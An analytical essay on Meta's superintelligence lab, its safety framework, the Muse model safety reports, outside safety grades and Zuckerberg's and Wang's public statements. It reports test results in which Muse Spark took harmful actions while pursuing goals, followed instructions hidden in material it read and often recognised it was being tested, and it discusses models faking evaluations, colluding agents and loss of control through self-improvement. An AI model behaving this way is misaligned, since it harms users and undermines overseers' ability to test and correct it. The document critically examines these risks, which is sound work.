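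A bigger weakness is that Wang, whom Zuckerberg hired to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also decides whether MSL's models are safe enough to release. The memo left open who would make that decision. As Chief AI Officer, Wang oversees the whole process and approves deployments, supported by a Director of Alignment and Risk whom he supervises. Meta lists further checks, including reviews by an internal governance team and oversight by the board, but Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the board.

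### The reports on the Muse models

The new framework commits Meta to publishing a safety report with each frontier release. The first, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), is more than 150 pages long. Meta announced the report on 8 April, the day it launched Muse Spark, but the report is dated 28 April.

Before adding safeguards, Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone trying to make or use them. It then trained the model to refuse such requests, added monitoring, and lowered the rating to "moderate or lower". On one test of hazardous biology requests, Muse Spark refused 98.0%, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The comparison somewhat favors Meta, because Meta tested Muse Spark with the product's safeguards switched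 on but tested its rivals' models through developer interfaces, without any extra protections in their apps.

The results on agents were worse. In a test of whether a model takes harmful actions when pursuing a goal, Muse Spark did so 47.7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly worse than Muse Spark. Muse Spark was also easier to hijack with instructions hidden in the material it was reading. Meta pointed out that Muse Spark was not yet acting as an agent with access to users' outside accounts and tools, and treated some of these figures as a baseline for future work. That was reasonable in April, but by September Meta was offering the public a personal agent. Meta had newer versions of the model by then.

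Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark showed the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had yet observed, meaning that the model often recognised that it was being tested. In Meta's own tests, the model's output raised the possibility that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. Meta found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, and none of those three was related to dangerous capabilities.

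Meta rated the risk of losing control "moderate or lower", mainly because Muse Spark was not capable enough to undermine testing or monitoring. But it conceded in a footnote that a sophisticated enough model could make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out. The footnote describes what the tests can establish more accurately than the much more confident launch-day post, in which Meta wrote that its evaluations "confirm" that the model lacks the autonomy needed to pose such risks.

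Meta has since published more of these reports. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that reasons longer and coordinates several agents, and gives it the same risk ratings as Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* adds interviews with the model about its training and deployment.

Meta initially published less about the safety of Muse Wonder. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in the model card, Meta again could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and rated the remaining risk with them as moderate or lower. Meta called the model "our most aligned model to date" and promised a full report with additional safety evaluations "soon". The framework only requires a report "in a timely manner", so this was not clearly a breach, but outsiders could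 use the model before they could read the full safety evidence.

### Outside grades

A panel of academics and governance experts grades companies from A+ to F for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Meta came last in the first edition, in December 2024, and Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* reproduced the scores. The later grades below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

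| Meta's grade | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (score) | F (0.65) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Risk assessment | D+ | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |

MSL deserves little credit for the first improvement, because the institute gave Meta a D, with a score of 1.06, in an edition published about two weeks after the memo. The 2025 framework is a more likely cause, as Meta published it between the first two editions.

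The rise in 2026 is easier to connect with MSL's work, because Meta's grades for safety frameworks and information sharing rose after it published a new framework and its first long safety report. However, its grade for current harms fell. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that Meta also moved from sixth place to fourth. But the scores of xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai dropped so far that Meta would have passed both without improving.

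The existential safety grade, which covers how a company plans to keep very powerful AI under control, is the closest to what Zuckerberg left out of the memo. Meta still received an F three months after adding loss of control to its framework. Five of the other eight companies in that edition also received an F, and Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest grade, a D+.

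## How Zuckerberg's and Wang's later statements compare

Three later public documents by Zuckerberg and Wang address much of what the memo left out. Zuckerberg signed the July 2025 letter and a much longer essay in August 2026. Wang's November 2026 post on X amounts to a warning about the technology their lab is building.

| | Memo, June 2025 | Letter, July 2025 | Essay, August 2026 | Wang's post, November 2026 |
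|---|---|---|---|---|
| What superintelligence is for | "Personal superintelligence for everyone", unexplained | Helping people pursue their own goals | Invention, directed by individuals | Greater human agency |
| How near it is | "Coming into sight" | "Now in sight" | Usable "in the next few years" | "Arriving" |
| What could go wrong | Not mentioned | Unnamed "safety concerns"; replacing people | Concentrated power, misuse, job losses, loss of control | Loss of control |
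| Open models | Not mentioned | Care over what to release | Some releases to resume | No position reported |

### The July letter

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of about 600 words dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg this time gave a reason for thinking superintelligence was near. He wrote that in recent months Meta had seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was slow but undeniable. He gave no example. The claim may well be true, since a company can use a middling model to speed up some of its own research, but on its own it is weak evidence of how close superintelligence was.

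He also said that "personal superintelligence" would know its users deeply, understand their goals and help achieve them, whether the goal was to make something or to be a better friend. He expected glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears to become people's main computing devices. He repeated the memo's points about computing power and products with billions of users, but not the one about his control of the company.

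Zuckerberg contrasted this vision with that of unnamed "others in the industry" who, he wrote, want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live on "a dole of its output". VentureBeat described this in its headline as a dig at OpenAI. That seems right, since OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But a company can want to build such a system without wanting everyone else to live on handouts, and Zuckerberg did not quote anyone who wanted that.

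Zuckerberg wrote two sentences on safety, saying that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about what it open-sourced. He then returned to empowering people, in a sentence beginning with "Still". This was more than the memo had said about safety, though he did not name any of the concerns. The press paid more attention to the remark on open source, because Meta had built its reputation in AI on giving models away.

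The letter is very probably the text that Wang recalled helping Zuckerberg write, given its title and its description of a personal agent. The August 2026 essay describes the agent in more detail, but Wang was talking about the time when MSL was founded.

### The balance-of-power argument

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg finally discussed the dangers at length. He listed job losses, cyberattacks, biological weapons, government surveillance and the loss of human control over AI. His answer to nearly all of them was a "balance of power", which he called the foundation of safety.

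Zuckerberg argued that because people's values conflict, nobody can build an AI that is aligned with all of them, and a single superintelligence would have to favour some people over others. Democracies and markets deal with such conflicts by letting people and institutions with competing interests check one another. He concluded that safety depends less on perfecting the technology than on who holds it, and that the best course is to give it to everyone.

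He illustrated this with the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, they could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, because neither side could win through better representation. He made the same argument about hacking. If only one person had a superintelligent hacker, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair weaknesses everywhere.

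Zuckerberg then extended the argument from powerful people to powerful AI. He proposed that many agents, each serving a different person, would check each other, as would rival labs whose models had different values. He also redefined alignment as an agent sharing its user's goals instead of its maker's, within legal and safety limits. He reasoned that people will not trust an agent that works against them, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, the developers must have solved alignment.

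His opening premise is true but doesn't fully support his conclusion. No AI can satisfy everyone about taxes or religion, but almost everyone wants to stay alive and to be able to switch the AI off. Making a superintelligence respect those wishes is a technical problem, and it doesn't require humanity to settle its other disagreements. The same problem would exist if there were a billion superintelligences instead of one.

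Wide use is also weak evidence that a model is aligned. People often adopt products that serve them badly. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, an article in The Argument, accused Zuckerberg of addicting teenagers to his social media platforms. A capable model might also behave well for years because it had no opportunity to misbehave. Mass use would expose ordinary faults quickly, which is valuable, but it would not show what a model would do once it could get away with more.

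### Hostile readers and better objections

Much of the reception was hostile. Platformer, a technology newsletter, called the essay "facile, self-serving", and 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* described the future in it as primarily good for Meta. Zuckerberg's argument does recommend his own company's product, and he wrote that the balance of power would favour institutions if other labs led. This self-interest is a reason to be suspicious of the argument, but it does not refute it.

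Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that Zuckerberg was "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but right about open-source AI, because people need shared access to such systems to defend things like voting machines from AI-assisted hacking. He objected that only Meta would benefit if everybody used AI that Meta had designed.

*The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a post on Jeremy Daly's website, objects that Zuckerberg offered a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could also regulate high-risk uses, require independent audits, make companies liable for harm or fund public research. One section is headed "A terminal to the king's computer", which fairly describes what most people would get, because their agents would run on Meta's machines and Meta could change them, raise the price or cut people off. Zuckerberg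 promised a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information, but that would not stop Meta from cutting off the user's access.

Yank-Jacobs pointed out that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power. This is awkward for Zuckerberg, who warns about concentration, although he could truthfully answer that he needs the machines to serve billions of people. Wide distribution is still a good answer to the danger of one company or government having a superintelligence to itself, if users really control what they receive.

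It is a much poorer answer to loss of control. The lawyer example works because a trial is a symmetrical contest with a judge, and many dangers are not. Someone who releases a new virus needs to succeed only once, whereas the defenders have to identify it, develop a treatment and get it to everybody. Zuckerberg conceded that biological risk called for "additional humility". He proposed tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of medicines, and both would help. He also said Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples began to appear, but the first example could be a catastrophic pandemic.

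Most of the billions of agents would also be copies of a few models, so they wouldn't provide billions of independent checks. A flaw in one model would affect all its copies at once. Rival labs would help, as Zuckerberg noted, but only if their models didn't share the flaw. And people would gain little from agents checking each other if the agents found it easier to cooperate among themselves.

### The problem of self-improvement

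Zuckerberg raised the strongest objection to his own theory, which is recursive self-improvement, where AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round. Once this is possible, he wrote, any lab that does not devote substantial computing power to it will fall behind. A self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. With a fraction of the world's computers, it could then become more powerful than everyone else combined and be the single superintelligence he fears.

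He suggested that one solution is for several labs to reach that point at about the same time, so that their systems check each other. But he admitted that it may be impossible to rely on such systems being benevolent. His main proposal was that labs should use enough computing power on self-improvement to stay competitive, while committing "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

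His own figure undermines this proposal. If labs give 90% of their computing power to the public and 10% to a system that becomes 100 times as efficient, the system will have about eleven times as much effective computing power as the public. Even with 1%, it would roughly match the other 99%. Zuckerberg says people must direct most of the intelligence, but he commits only to giving them most of the computing power. In the situation he is worried about, they could have most of the computing power without directing most of the intelligence.

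He could reply that labs would pass the gains on, making the public's share more efficient too. This would restore the balance if it happened quickly, and he does say that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months. But months may be too slow when the system making the discoveries is also using them to make more. Someone would also have to make sure that the system shared its discoveries.

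More surprisingly, Zuckerberg stated that an AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition" advancing its own goals. This isn't necessarily true, because a lab could set the goal and let the AI choose the methods. But if he believes it, he is proposing to reserve computing power for AIs that pursue their own goals. He wrote that this "is not inherently harmful" as long as people keep the balance of power, and that labs should watch such systems carefully and coordinate if they see signs of harm.

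The competitive pressure he described is also the best argument for a pause, which Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has called for. If a lab that holds back alone loses the race, restraint works only if labs hold back together. Zuckerberg objects that foreign labs would keep going while American ones waited. This is a serious objection to a pause in one country, but a much weaker one to an international pause that governments could verify, which he did not discuss.

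### Governments, open models and the board

The essay contains more specific commitments than either earlier document. Zuckerberg proposed that labs give the government "intermediate training checkpoints", which are saved copies of a model still in training, along with engineers to help officials use them. The government would see the model earlier than in a review of the finished product, and could begin fixing weaknesses in critical systems before the public received it. Zuckerberg did not propose letting the government stop a release.

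He wrote that a policy delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones race ahead. But he acknowledged that taking longer might be safer when American labs had a lead of more than a few months, so he wanted close cooperation with the government rather than a fixed review period.

Zuckerberg moved part of the way back to Meta's old position on open models. Griffin and Wagner (2026) noted in Bloomberg's *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that the company had pivoted over the previous year after investing heavily in Llama. Zuckerberg now promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon", conceding that Meta had stopped. Meta released a small downloadable model, Muse Glimmer, the same day. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* reported that Meta also intended to release the weights of a version of Muse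 Spark, and that users of the downloadable model would not get everything that went into making it.

The word "some" is consistent with the care Zuckerberg promised in the July letter. It fits less well with the balance of power, because downloaded weights are the only form of distribution Meta cannot later withdraw. If Meta keeps its strongest models closed, the public's power will still depend largely on Meta.

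The most striking change from the memo is in how Zuckerberg writes about his own authority. In the memo, he counted the company's structure as an advantage. He later wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how to deploy superintelligence. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them.

This arrangement is better than leaving the matter to Zuckerberg and Wang, but it has two limits. Zuckerberg could use his voting control to replace a board that opposed him. The arrangement also covers only releases, while he described the most dangerous scenario as a lab that trains powerful models and keeps them for itself. A self-improving system could run inside Meta without the board ever reviewing it for release.

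### September: each lab for itself

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for "pacing" AI development, as Yank-Jacobs recounts. Zuckerberg did not join them. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported his view that it was up to each company to make its technology safe.

In a post on X, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that each lab already has an incentive to be careful, because customers will reject misaligned agents and labs face liability if their models cause harm. He said Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, without waiting for anyone else to do the same. He also said that MSL already used independent evaluators in several areas and that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people.

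The delay is good evidence that Meta will sometimes give up time for safety. It also shows that Zuckerberg's worry about lost months applies mainly to delays that governments impose. But the incentives he described are strongest for faults that customers notice. A model working on AI research inside a lab has no customers to reject it, and liability is of little use after a disaster that no company could pay for.

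Zuckerberg did support at least one joint effort. According to Yank-Jacobs, he wrote the safety statement that the lab chiefs signed at the White House that month. President Trump called the statement "morally binding", but Yank-Jacobs called it toothless and argued that Meta was now capable enough to pressure more cautious labs into cutting corners.

### Wang's warning

Two months later Wang sounded much more alarmed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. Wang responded on X on 22 November. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison, and wrote that models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. He said the remaining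 obstacles were know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation.

Wang found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than humans in every field (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). The statement about superintelligence is more awkward for Meta because it isn't limited to unconstrained self-improvement, which no lab says it wants. If he is right, nobody would control such a system even if everybody were given one.

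Wang also criticised "lazy thinking" in the industry. IANS's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026) quoted him describing this as the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and said the whole industry needed to depart from its "default path". Zuckerberg would agree about the handover, since he too wants people to direct AI. But he had treated the arrival of superintelligence as settled in both the letter and the essay, and complained in the essay that AI developers' talk was "so filled with doom".

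The post had more than 8 million views within half a day, according to a count Lichtenberg cited, and it alarmed people on both the left and the right. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former speechwriter, called it "madness", with an expletive, and wanted elected officials to stop the labs. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more such warnings it would take. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The journalist Jemele Hill compared the moment to the scene in a disaster film where everyone ignores the scientist.

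Wang answered Favreau the same weekend. He wrote that his point was that "this path is not inevitable", and that he was proud of what he and Zuckerberg had done on safety. He cited Meta's growing investment in safety, the delay to Muse and Zuckerberg's call for labs to devote most of their computing power to customers. All of this predated the post, so it is hard to see which part was the different action he was asking for.

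Writing about opponents of a handover in general, Mowshowitz (2026) said in the weekly newsletter *AI #197* that "‘Handover is not the plan’ is not a plan." Mowshowitz argued that once a superintelligence exists, there will be strong pressure to let it take over, and that every known alternative looks worse in some respect. Wang is unusually able to act on his own warning because he runs one of the labs and approves its releases, but he did not say that MSL would stop or slow any of its work.

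Neither Wang's quoted words nor Meta's statements support the claim, made in some online accounts, that Meta or Wang personally supports an immediate ban on recursive self-improvement. Euronews' *Meta advierte contra ceder el control humano a la superinteligencia* (2026) has a headline about Meta warning against ceding human control, which is not a call for a ban. Zuckerberg's position in August was that labs should do enough self-improvement to remain competitive, and Wang endorsed the accompanying limit on computing power in his reply to Favreau. That limit would leave a minority share of computing power for self-improvement, and neither man has said how large that share may be.
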